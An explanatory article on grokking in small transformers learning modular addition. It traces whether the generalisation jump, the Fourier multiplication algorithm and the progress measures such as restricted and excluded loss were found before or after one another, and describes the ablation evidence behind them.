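# Grokking in modular addition: whether the transition was detected before or after the mechanism was understood

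## What happens when a network groks modular addition, and what would it mean to detect it?

Some neural networks show a delay in learning called grokking. The network first gets its training examples almost perfectly right while doing no better than chance on examples it hasn't seen. Training continues, often for many times longer than that first stage took. Then, in a comparatively short period called the transition, accuracy on the unseen examples rises from near chance to near 100%.

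Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their main example, a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned division modulo 97. It fit its training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 updates, but it needed close to a million to do as well on the remaining examples and showed very little sign of generalising in the first 100,000. Later researchers mostly studied a related task, modular addition, because its rule is well known and they could look for it inside the network.

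### Adding on a clock

Adding modulo p means adding as usual and subtracting p if the total reaches p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns. The experimenter randomly picks some entries as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set. The network has to fill in these blanks, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku. It receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so it isn't told that 5 comes after 4. Because the table is finite, the experimenter can check every blank, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out, so test accuracy is exact rather than an estimate.

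For each question, the network produces p scores, called logits, one per possible answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer gets the top score. Loss is calculated by converting the scores into probabilities and taking minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the training set. Loss can fall a long way while accuracy stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. The loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.8, but accuracy may stay at zero because some wrong answer remains slightly ahead. A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anything sudden happened inside the network.

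Many different settings of the weights fit the same training set. In Zhao's example, a network learning addition modulo 5 has seen 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A memorising solution stores those three facts and gives no useful answer for 2 + 4, while a generalising solution computes the sum and gets 1. Both solutions are perfect on the three training examples, so training loss cannot distinguish them.

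Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Once the network has fitted its training set, there is little loss left to reduce, but weight decay continues. It can slowly push the network through settings that all fit the training examples, towards ones with smaller weights. If the rule for modular addition needs smaller weights than a lookup table of the training examples, the network drifts from the table to the rule. Zhao offers this as a schematic account, not a theorem.

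### The main experiment

Most later work refers back to an experiment by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They set p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs, and trained a network on 30% of them, about 3,830. The remaining 8,900 or so formed the test set, on which guessing would score under 1%.

Nanda and colleagues used a single-layer transformer that reads three symbols, "a", "b" and "=". An embedding table turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, where a block of 512 neurons (the MLP) processes it, and a final matrix converts the result into 113 logits. They trained the network with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so each update also shrank every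 weight by about a thousandth. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), each consisting of one update on the entire training set.

Training accuracy reached 100% early on. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. The same pattern appeared in all five runs, each started from a different random seed.

The delay depends heavily on the training setup. When Nanda and colleagues used enough training data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. When they removed weight decay without adding other regularisation, their networks did not grok at all. That result does not hold for every task and optimiser, since Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run described above. The strength of weight decay also affects timing. In the slightly larger transformers of *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics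 for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), the jump came at step 3,398 on average with weight decay at 1, and by about step 1,528 with weight decay at 2.

### Waves on the numbers 0 to p − 1

One piece of mathematics runs through everything that researchers later found in these networks. Take any list of p values, one for each of the numbers 0 to p − 1. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites that list as a sum of waves:

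g(x) = c + Σ [α_k cos(w_k x) + β_k sin(w_k x)], with w_k = 2πk/p.

The wave with frequency w_k completes k cycles as x goes once round the clock. For odd p, the sum runs from k = 1 to (p − 1)/2, because higher values of k only repeat the same waves. With p = 113, there are 56 frequencies with two coefficients each, plus one constant, which makes 113 numbers, the same as in the original list. The transform rewrites the list in another form without losing or adding information.

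The Fourier transform changes which lists look simple. With p = 5, the list 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 has no obvious pattern, but it is the single wave cos(2πx/5), so the transform reduces it to one coefficient. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 looks simpler, but written in waves it is 1/5 + 2/5 cos(w_1 x) + 2/5 cos(w_2 x), which uses every available frequency in equal measure.

The same thing happens at any p, and with tables over two inputs, where the building blocks are products of a wave in a and a wave in b. An isolated fact, such as a lookup table stores, spreads over all the frequencies, while a periodic pattern needs only a few. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their trained networks is periodic. It turns the inputs into angles, adds the angles and reads off the answer with cosines.

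### Mechanism, checkpoint, progress measure

That algorithm is an example of a mechanism, the computation that the trained weights carry out to produce the answer. The parts of the network that carry it out, and the connections between them, make up a circuit. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Checkpoints let a researcher examine the network as it was at epoch 5,000, for example, using tools developed after the run.

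A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly during training and moves before a sudden change in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues, who took the idea from earlier work on a different task, add that it should have a causal link to the change. This condition matters because memorising the training set also comes before grokking in every run, as *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) observes, but is not a sign that grokking is near. A measure that gives early warning on one task may not do so on another. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applied standard progress measures to a different grokking task and found no clear signal much ahead of the visible improvement.

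According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the mechanism of the finished network and then compute it on earlier checkpoints. This habit causes most of the confusion about whether detection or understanding came first.

### Three senses of "before"

Did researchers detect the transition before they understood the mechanism? The answer depends on what the word "before" is ordering.

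"Before or after" may refer to the order of events within a single training run. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the circuit forms before test accuracy jumps. They could establish this order years after the run if someone had kept the checkpoints.

The order of discovery is a historical question about who noticed the jump, who worked out the algorithm, who proposed the measures, and when. It can't be determined from the order of events inside a network.

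Order in definition concerns whether somebody could write down the formula for a measure without knowing the mechanism. They could for the sum of the squared weights, but not for restricted loss, which is the loss when one keeps only the waves that the finished network relies on. That formula makes sense only if one already knows that the network works in waves.

Restricted loss starts to fall before test accuracy jumps during training, but it came after the jump in the history of the research. The researchers who devised it already knew about the jump, and they needed to know the network's algorithm to define the measure.

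Knowing the general algorithm is not enough to compute restricted loss while a network trains, because the frequencies differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues took theirs from the final network, so their measure is retrospective, meaning that its definition uses information from the finished network or the completed run. A prospective measure is one that somebody could compute and act on during the run, using what they know at that moment.

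### Four things "detecting the transition" can mean

The least demanding way to detect grokking is to plot test accuracy and see when it jumps past a chosen threshold. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* dates the onset to the first step at which test accuracy crosses 99%. The threshold is a convention, and Zhao notes that moving it from 95% to 99% can change the measured delay. This method requires held-out questions with known answers but no theory, and it gives no advance warning of the jump.

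Detecting the transition from the training data alone is harder, because training accuracy has already been at 100% for thousands of steps. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) points out that two networks can both have mastered their training set and both be failing the test, even though one is about to grok and the other never will. Power and colleagues' networks, for example, never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Any signal therefore has to come from something other than accuracy. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a statistic computed on the training examples, whose spread falls as a small network learns addition modulo 37. The paper reports that the overall size of the weights, a much cruder measure that requires no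 examples, gave a slightly earlier signal.

Forecasting an event means saying in advance when it will happen. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes that the forecaster should see only the run so far and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. The test should also include runs in which the event never happens, so that false alarms can be counted. Howe's work on small language models shows why the lead time needs reporting. Two rules ranked 30 runs equally well by when a certain copying ability would appear, but one typically gave 975 steps of warning and the other 50. Howe calls the second a nowcast because it amounts to catching the event in progress.

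Some forecasts use only the training settings. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits the onset time to these settings, and in its formula doubling the share of data used for training cuts the onset time to about a quarter. The fit covers only the 297 runs that grokked, so it doesn't predict whether a network will grok. Other forecasts update as training proceeds. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports final errors under 20% on all ten of its runs and an average lead of 12,370 steps. That lead is counted from the first prediction that turned out to be accurate, and nobody can tell which prediction that is until the network groks. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

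Locating the transition means finding which weights, neurons or attention heads change. (*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* uses "localizing" in its title to mean finding when the transition happens.) A test accuracy curve can date the jump to within a few steps without showing where in the network to look, so locating the transition is the kind of detection that would most help someone searching for an unknown mechanism. But there may be no single part that changes abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments on another ability in which many attention heads changed gradually and only their combined effect was abrupt, so a search for one part that jumped would have found nothing.

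## In what order were the jump, the algorithm and the progress measures found?

The jump came first, the algorithm second, and the measures built from the algorithm third. Power and colleagues reported the jump in January 2022 without explaining how their networks arrived at the right answers. It puzzled Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, who analyzed a small trained network to find out what algorithm it was using. He then devised restricted loss and its counterpart, excluded loss, which is the loss on the training examples with the waves that the finished network relies on removed.

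Nanda published the algorithm and the first versions of both progress measures on the same day, 15 August 2022, so publication dates can't establish which he found first. The evidence for that order is his own account and the formulas.

### January 2022: a jump without an explanation

Power and colleagues detected grokking simply by plotting test accuracy, and they also measured its timing. In a task that involved combining rearrangements of five objects, they trained networks on 25–30% of the possible combinations. Removing 1% of that training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples to generalize as networks trained with most other changes to the setup.

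None of this reveals what the networks were computing. Power and colleagues saw that the numbers in modular addition lay around a circle in a map of the output weights, but they didn't work out an algorithm from it. They planned to test whether generalisation correlates with flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. One can compute flatness without knowing the mechanism, so if the plan had produced a good early signal, a progress measure might have been found before the algorithm.

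### July 2022: a measure that came from theory

The idea of a hidden progress measure comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which trained networks on a different task, sparse parity. The input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1 at random. The label is the product of the values at k of the positions, and the network has to work out which ones.

On this task, a learner that picks a set of positions wrong by even one is no more accurate than chance, because the product over that set matches the label exactly half the time. Most of the training curves therefore showed a long stretch with no visible progress and then a rapid fall in error.

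Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the explanation that training searches blindly until it gets lucky. A blind search would succeed very early in some runs, but they saw no such early successes in a million random trials. The time to success also depended on k. On small problems, it grew roughly as a power of n, with the exponent set by k, whereas a blind search through the weights should take time exponential in n.

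Their alternative starts from the first training step. One example is a single neuron that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise, with every weight starting at 1. With five inputs, of which two matter, an exact calculation averaged over all possible inputs shows that the first step pushes each of the two relevant weights upwards with strength 3/16 and each of the other three downwards with strength 1/16. The relevant positions therefore already stand out, although this does not show in the neuron's accuracy.

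Barak and colleagues trace this difference to a "Fourier gap". In this setting, Fourier analysis splits a function of ±1 inputs into products of those inputs, rather than into sine and cosine waves. The gap shrinks as n grows, in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2) for this neuron, but training can build on it step by step. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, they proved that when k is at least 3 and n is large, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time it takes to reach a perfect solution.

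The theory also suggests what to track:

ρ(t) = the largest value of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)| over all weights i.

This measure is the furthest any one weight has moved since training began. It rises while the error stays flat, and it behaves differently when the network trains on pure noise. Its formula doesn't use the relevant positions or anything else about the finished network, so one could compute it during a run.

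Barak and colleagues also had a jump to explain, but they derived their measure from a theory of what training amplifies rather than by analyzing a trained network. They could do this because parity is simple enough for the calculation. Even so, their main theorem for ordinary networks requires special starting weights and a number of examples per step that grows at least as fast as n^k, while in practice the networks often succeeded with one example per step.

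Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so they had no memorisation stage and weren't strictly cases of grokking. Barak and colleagues did observe grokking when they reused a small training set and added weight decay.

### August 2022: the algorithm

Nanda had no comparable theory for modular addition, but he had a clue from Tom Lieberum, who reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer and noticed that its activations and weights were strongly periodic. Lieberum noticed this before the algorithm was found, but his observation was about the network's internals and wasn't an early sign of the jump.

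Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published their results in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a long post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Nanda writes there that he "did not predict or understand this algorithm in advance" and found it only by reverse-engineering the weights. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he recalled having no idea why grokking happened but thinking that it should be possible to reverse-engineer such a small network. He spent a week and a half staring at the weights to work out what they did, and another week or two refining the answer. The algorithm seemed obvious to him by the time of the interview, but he stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand.

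In a footnote to the post, Nanda mentions a friend who came up with the algorithm independently while exploring grokking, and he told AXRP about a DeepMind researcher who had done the same, quite possibly the same person. He doesn't say when or how the other discovery happened, so somebody may have reached the algorithm earlier, or by reasoning alone. But Nanda describes the friend as already working on grokking, which would mean the jump was again found first.

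Nanda writes in the post that he was on holiday and the puzzle hooked him. The post also has a section on why the work matters for AI safety, including the worry that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in large models, but he calls this case "post-hoc reasoning". By his account, he did not find the algorithm while trying to build a warning system.

### From the algorithm to the measures

On the podcast, Nanda says he reverse-engineered the algorithm, then devised ways to measure progress towards it, then applied them to the network at different points in training. He says he had concentrated on understanding the final network, and what happened during training "just fell out".

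The formulas support his account. To compute excluded loss as the August post defines it, one writes the network's outputs as a sum of waves in the inputs x and y, deletes the terms cos(w(x + y)) and sin(w(x + y)) for a chosen frequency w, and measures the loss on the training set. With p = 113, the sum has 12,769 terms. Anybody who singled out those two probably already knew, or at least strongly suspected, that the network computes its answers from them.

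The post also contains a precursor to restricted loss, called "trig loss". The full paper followed in January 2023, with Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt as additional authors. Both versions include a statement of who did what.

| Contribution | August 2022 post | January 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing grokking in a one-layer transformer | Lieberum | Lieberum |
| Noticing the periodicity | Lieberum | Lieberum |
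| Working out the algorithm | Nanda | Nanda |
| Excluded loss | Nanda, as part of analysing the training run | Nanda |
| Restricted loss | Nanda, as "trig loss" | Nanda |
| Gini coefficient (how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies) | Not in the post | Chan |
| Tests with other random seeds and network designs | Not credited separately | Smith and Chan |
| Suggesting the "progress measure" framing | Not credited | Steinhardt |

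The two statements agree where they overlap, apart from a small discrepancy over whether Lieberum's early work was on modular subtraction or addition. Nanda is the source for both the algorithm and the two main measures, so his recollection of the order is strong evidence.

The origin of the phrase "progress measure" is less clear. The 2023 paper credits Steinhardt with suggesting the frame, but the August post, which doesn't list him as an author, already describes excluded loss as a progress measure. Nanda has since edited the post, which now asks readers to cite the 2023 paper, so the phrase may not have been in the original version. Barak and colleagues had made the general idea public a month before the post, and Nanda and Lieberum mention that group's work on parity as a setting worth studying. Barak and colleagues later revised their paper to say that their results corroborate those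 of Nanda and Lieberum.

The concept of a progress measure was public before the algorithm, and only the measures tailored to modular addition came later. The August post also tracks the sum of the squared weights, which can be computed without knowing the algorithm.

This order doesn't settle whether another one was possible. Somebody might have tracked a general-purpose quantity, noticed that the network was changing long before its test accuracy did, and then found out what was changing. Nanda never tried that route because he began with the finished network, so his success is no evidence that it would have failed. A single history also can't show that the progress measures could only be found after the algorithm. On sparse parity a theory of training was enough, and nobody has ruled out that a good enough theory would have been enough for modular addition too.

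### How the claim changed between versions

The 2022 title describes the work as an analysis of grokking, while the 2023 title puts progress measures first, and the argument changed accordingly. In 2022, Nanda and Lieberum begin with grokking and claim that it is really about phase changes, meaning sudden improvements in some ability during training. They then present the reverse-engineered algorithm and use the measures to show how it developed. The 2023 paper begins with the general problem of abilities that appear abruptly in neural networks, proposes looking for progress measures that underlie them, and presents reverse engineering as a way to find such measures. This is a reasonable order for an argument, but it differs from the order of the research.

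The paper has two abstracts. In the one for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, Nanda and colleagues write that they define measures that "precede the grokking phase transition on this task". In the preprint abstract, they write that the measures "allow us to study the dynamics of training" and divide it into phases. The conference wording describes the order of events within a training run, but a hurried reader could think the researchers predicted the transition. There is no claim about timing in the preprint abstract. In both abstracts, they say they used their understanding of the algorithm to define the measures.

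A second change is in how sudden the whole process is said to be. In August, Nanda and Lieberum described the generalising circuit as developing smoothly for thousands of epochs and then rapidly, in a phase change of its own, shortly before test performance caught up. The preprint abstract attributes grokking to gradual strengthening of the circuit followed by removal of the memorised solution, rather than to a sudden shift. Either description can fit a curve that slopes gently for a long time and then steepens, but the later one better suits a paper about smooth progress measures.

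Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, asked Nanda whether progress measures could help anyone foresee rapid changes. Nanda replied that preparing the paper for submission had meant crafting a narrative. He seems to have found the one he and his coauthors chose less compelling than others, though better suited to academic conventions. He summarized the project by saying that he was confused by grokking, built a small example of it, reverse-engineered the example exhaustively and used the result to work out what was going on.

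He also said that a major weakness of the measures was that they required understanding the final circuit first. As one remedy, he suggested reverse-engineering a smaller model, or one trained on a toy version of the task, and applying the findings to the larger model. The algorithm would still be found before the measure, but if the two models shared a mechanism, both could be found before the larger model made its jump.

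## How was the algorithm read out of the finished network?

Nanda worked backwards from the trained weights to find what he and his colleagues call the Fourier multiplication algorithm. It adds two numbers, a and b, by turning a clock hand through one angle for a, then another for b, and checking where the hand ends up.

Each number a stands for a turn through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a chosen frequency. Adding p to a number adds wp = 2πk to the angle, which is k full turns and returns the hand to the same place. Adding angles therefore adds the numbers modulo p.

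### The algorithm, step by step

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which give the positions of the hand for a and for b.
2. Combine the two turns with the trigonometric identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by turning the hand back through wc: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less.
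4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add up the scores, giving each frequency a weight α_k: logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

Looking up a sine is easy for a small network. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda explains that the embedding is a lookup table, so the network only has to store the value of each wave at 113 points. Scoring the answers is also easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and the output weights can hold them. The hard part is multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), because both values depend on the inputs and a neural network mostly computes weighted sums, which can't multiply one input by another.

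Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. For k = 1, w is about 51.4 degrees, and the lookup gives cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The identities turn these into cos(8w) = 0.62 and sin(8w) = 0.78. Those are also the cosine and sine of w itself, so the hand points at 1. Scoring all seven answers at each of the three available frequencies gives this table:

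| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but two wrong answers follow at 0.62. Those two differ from one frequency to the next, so adding the columns leaves every wrong answer with a low total. The wrong answers tie exactly in this example only because it uses every available frequency at equal weight.

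With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. The right answer still scores highest, so accuracy would be perfect, but the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands to bring the loss close to zero.

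Nanda and colleagues show how adding frequencies helps. At frequency 35, the answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990, which cancels its high score at frequency 14. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. With equal weights on their main network's five frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

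### Repeating patterns

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that their network computes its answers this way: repeating patterns throughout the network, the weights that produce the logits, the behaviour of individual neurons, and the effects of removing parts. They describe the repeating patterns as only suggestive, but the analysis started with them.

An analyst can run the network on every pair of inputs, a and b, and plot any internal quantity, such as the output of one neuron, as a heatmap with a on one axis and b on the other. The patterns in these heatmaps repeated at regular intervals. For example, the pattern for one attention head had frequency 35, and the pattern for one neuron had frequency 42.

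Earlier researchers had found circles when they reduced the embedding table to two dimensions. Nanda and Lieberum explain that plotting cos(wx) against sin(wx) gives a circle, so the circles are a by-product of the waves. In their network, the two largest components had different frequencies and didn't form a circle, so someone relying on that plot alone could have missed the waves.

In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) describes the key idea as noticing that the patterns looked periodic and trying a Fourier transform. He applied it to the embedding table and found that only six of the 56 frequencies were present to any real extent. A table of random numbers would not be concentrated in a few frequencies like this, because the Fourier transform only rotates the table, and random numbers look much the same after a rotation.

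Five of the six frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appear in the later parts of the network. Nanda and colleagues call them the key frequencies. Of the 12,769 possible wave terms in the logits, only 20 are non-negligible, four for each key frequency.

The analysis depended on choosing the right kind of wave, as work on multiplication shows. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of network with the same settings to multiply modulo 113. The network memorised its training set by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. With the usual Fourier transform, Nguyen found no key frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern and reported that multiplication needs all frequencies.

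Nguyen then sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so every number except 0 is a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers modulo 113 sorted this way, the same trained network had four key frequencies and 496 neurons each tuned to a single one.

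The idea of reordering the numbers came from the algebra of the task. An analyst could not have got it from the jump or its timing, because the training curves for addition and multiplication look much alike.

### From the output weights back to the neurons

The output weights allow a more direct test. A single matrix describes how the 512 neurons affect the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues ignored a second route to the logits that bypasses the neurons, because cutting it left accuracy unchanged. Such a matrix could contain up to 113 independent patterns, but ten of them, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five key frequencies, accounted for nearly all of it. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix.

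This matches the scoring step, and it leads to a prediction that could have failed. If the network multiplies some combination of neurons by cos(wc), then that combination ought to equal cos(w(a + b)), up to a constant. For frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues found that its two largest terms were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's coefficients nearly satisfy this. A single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) accounts for 93.2% of the variation in this combination, and for between 93.2% and 98.2% across all ten. Nothing in the training setup required this identity, so I find the match hard to explain unless the network is adding angles.

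The formula also fits the logits as a whole. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 questions, or about 1.4 million numbers. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted weight for each key frequency, accounts for 95% of their variation.

To explain the multiplication step, Nanda and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a formula that uses a single frequency and nine terms: a constant, the cosine and sine of wa and of wb, and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a formula accounts for more than 85% of the variation. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, with 44 in the group for frequency 14, and each group affects the logits only at its own frequency. Nanda told AXRP that the output weights use only two combinations of the nine terms, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).

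Two parts of the network compute the products of waves. An attention head multiplies the information it carries by an attention weight, and here both depend on the inputs. Two of the four heads create products of waves this way, while the other two seem to strengthen the key frequencies.

The neurons also multiply, which surprised Nanda. They do it by replacing negative sums with zero. Nanda and Lieberum give the example of a neuron whose weighted sum is 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb). Its output is roughly

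0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb).

Cutting off the negative values has created a product that was not in the input.

### Removing parts of the network

A formula can closely fit a network's activity without capturing what determines its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced or removed parts of the computation, a method known as ablation, and measured the loss again.

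| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons' outputs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that the output weights use | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
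| Remove only those ten combinations | 5.27 |

Without the ten combinations (last row), the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any single key frequency from the logits also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

Several ablations lowered the loss. A likely reason is that the finished network still contains traces of memorisation, which add noise on unseen questions. Nanda and Lieberum note that the network's loss is still slightly lower on the training examples than on unseen ones. But all these losses are so close to zero that the improvements make no practical difference to the answers.

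Nanda ran every possible question through the network, treated the results as one huge table, and then removed waves from that table, rather than altering the inputs and rerunning the network. On AXRP, he called this a "kind of weird thing to do" and said it was reasonable to object to it. The method also requires a task small enough to run every possible question.

Restricted loss and excluded loss apply the same kind of ablation to earlier checkpoints.

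### What the analysis needed from the training run

All four lines of evidence come from a single set of weights, saved after 40,000 epochs. None uses an earlier checkpoint or the timing of the jump. The analyst needed to know that the network could answer unseen questions, but could learn this from one test of the finished network.

The training history influenced which checkpoint Nanda studied. The run continued to epoch 50,000, and another, much smaller change occurred at around epoch 43,000, when the network began attending to the equals sign and test loss rose slightly while training loss fell. Nanda and Lieberum didn't understand this change and didn't think it was central to grokking, so they used weights from before it. They needed the training curves to make that choice, but the change came some 30,000 epochs after the jump.

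Networks that never grokked are a better test of whether the jump was needed to find the algorithm. Networks trained on 60% or more of the addition table generalized without a delay, yet the same analysis still found the Fourier multiplication algorithm in them. An analyst could therefore have found the algorithm in a network without ever seeing grokking.

### Other seeds, primes and designs

The other four runs of the main experiment produced the same algorithm. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and keeping only those frequencies lowered it, as in the main run.

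Nanda and colleagues then varied the setup. The table shows how many key frequencies they found and how much of the variation in the logits a sum of cosines explains.

| Setup | Runs | Key frequencies | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1 | 5 | 95% |
| 40–90% of the table as training data | 6 | 2–5 | 64–99% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84–92% |
| p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 89–98% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95–99% |
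| Dropout of 50% | 3 | 5–7 | 86–89% |
| Dropout of 20% | 3 | 8–9 | 71–74% |

The 64% figure comes from one run, trained on 80% of the table, in which the analysis picked out only two frequencies. The other five runs with varying amounts of data were all above 91%.

The networks in the last two rows used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, instead of weight decay. The evidence for the algorithm is weaker here because the embeddings, unlike the main network's, were not concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training and that dropout encourages them to keep spare copies of everything. They conclude that all their networks that generalised with weight decay use "some variation" of the algorithm. That wording allows for differences, and later researchers distinguished a "clock" version from a "pizza" version.

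Even the small number of key frequencies depends on the network's design. Nanda and Lieberum also examined a simpler network with no attention heads, which used the same trigonometric method but had a group of three to seven neurons for every available frequency.

The readout has also worked on a diffusion model, a very different type of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one to add numbers shown as pictures and found the same products of waves in a and b inside it.

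### What stayed unexplained

Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. That is fair as a description of what the network computes at each stage, but some details remained unclear. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, which the neurons don't use. One group of neurons is always active, so the cut-off at zero never affects them, and Nanda and Lieberum weren't sure what these neurons contribute. The two also didn't work out how the network stores its memorised answers.

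*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) later added some detail about neurons, using simpler networks without attention. It found that the input weights look more like square waves, which switch between two values, than smooth waves. It also found a rule for the waves' phases, or how far each wave is shifted. If a neuron's input waves have phases φ_a and φ_b, its output wave has phase φ_a + φ_b. This fits the algorithm, because multiplying cos(wa + φ_a) by cos(wb + φ_b) produces a term in cos(w(a + b) + φ_a + φ_b), and the output wave needs the same phase to line up with that term.

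*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the neurons in two-layer networks combine through an alignment of phases, which it says lets the network take something like a majority vote among frequencies.

The algorithm can be read from the finished network, but finding out why training settled on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 requires looking at how the network changed during training. As far as Nanda and Lieberum can tell, the choice is arbitrary. On AXRP, Nanda described evidence, which he called circumstantial, that the random starting weights may influence it. In one comparison, the part of the embedding that ended up representing a certain wave already leaned towards that wave before training, though he couldn't remember exactly how he had run the check.

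## How are the progress measures built from the algorithm, and what did they show?

Nanda and colleagues applied the ablations that had confirmed the algorithm in the finished network to checkpoints from throughout training, which let them follow the algorithm as it developed while test accuracy was still near chance. They tracked four quantities, which differ in how much one has to know to compute them.

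### Four measures and what each requires

Restricted loss measures how well a checkpoint would do if it could use only the finished network's algorithm. To compute it, one runs the checkpoint on all 12,769 input pairs and writes the logits as a sum of waves in a and b. One then keeps only the constant term and the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b) at each key frequency, and measures the loss again. In the August 2022 version, Nanda and Lieberum calculated restricted loss separately on the training examples and the unseen ones. The two curves were almost identical, which is good evidence that this filtering removes nearly everything the network has memorised.

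Excluded loss does the reverse, measuring the loss on the training examples after only the key frequencies are removed from the logits. A memorised example is spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect it, while the Fourier multiplication algorithm can't work without the key ones. The August version removed one frequency at a time, whereas the 2023 version removes all five together.

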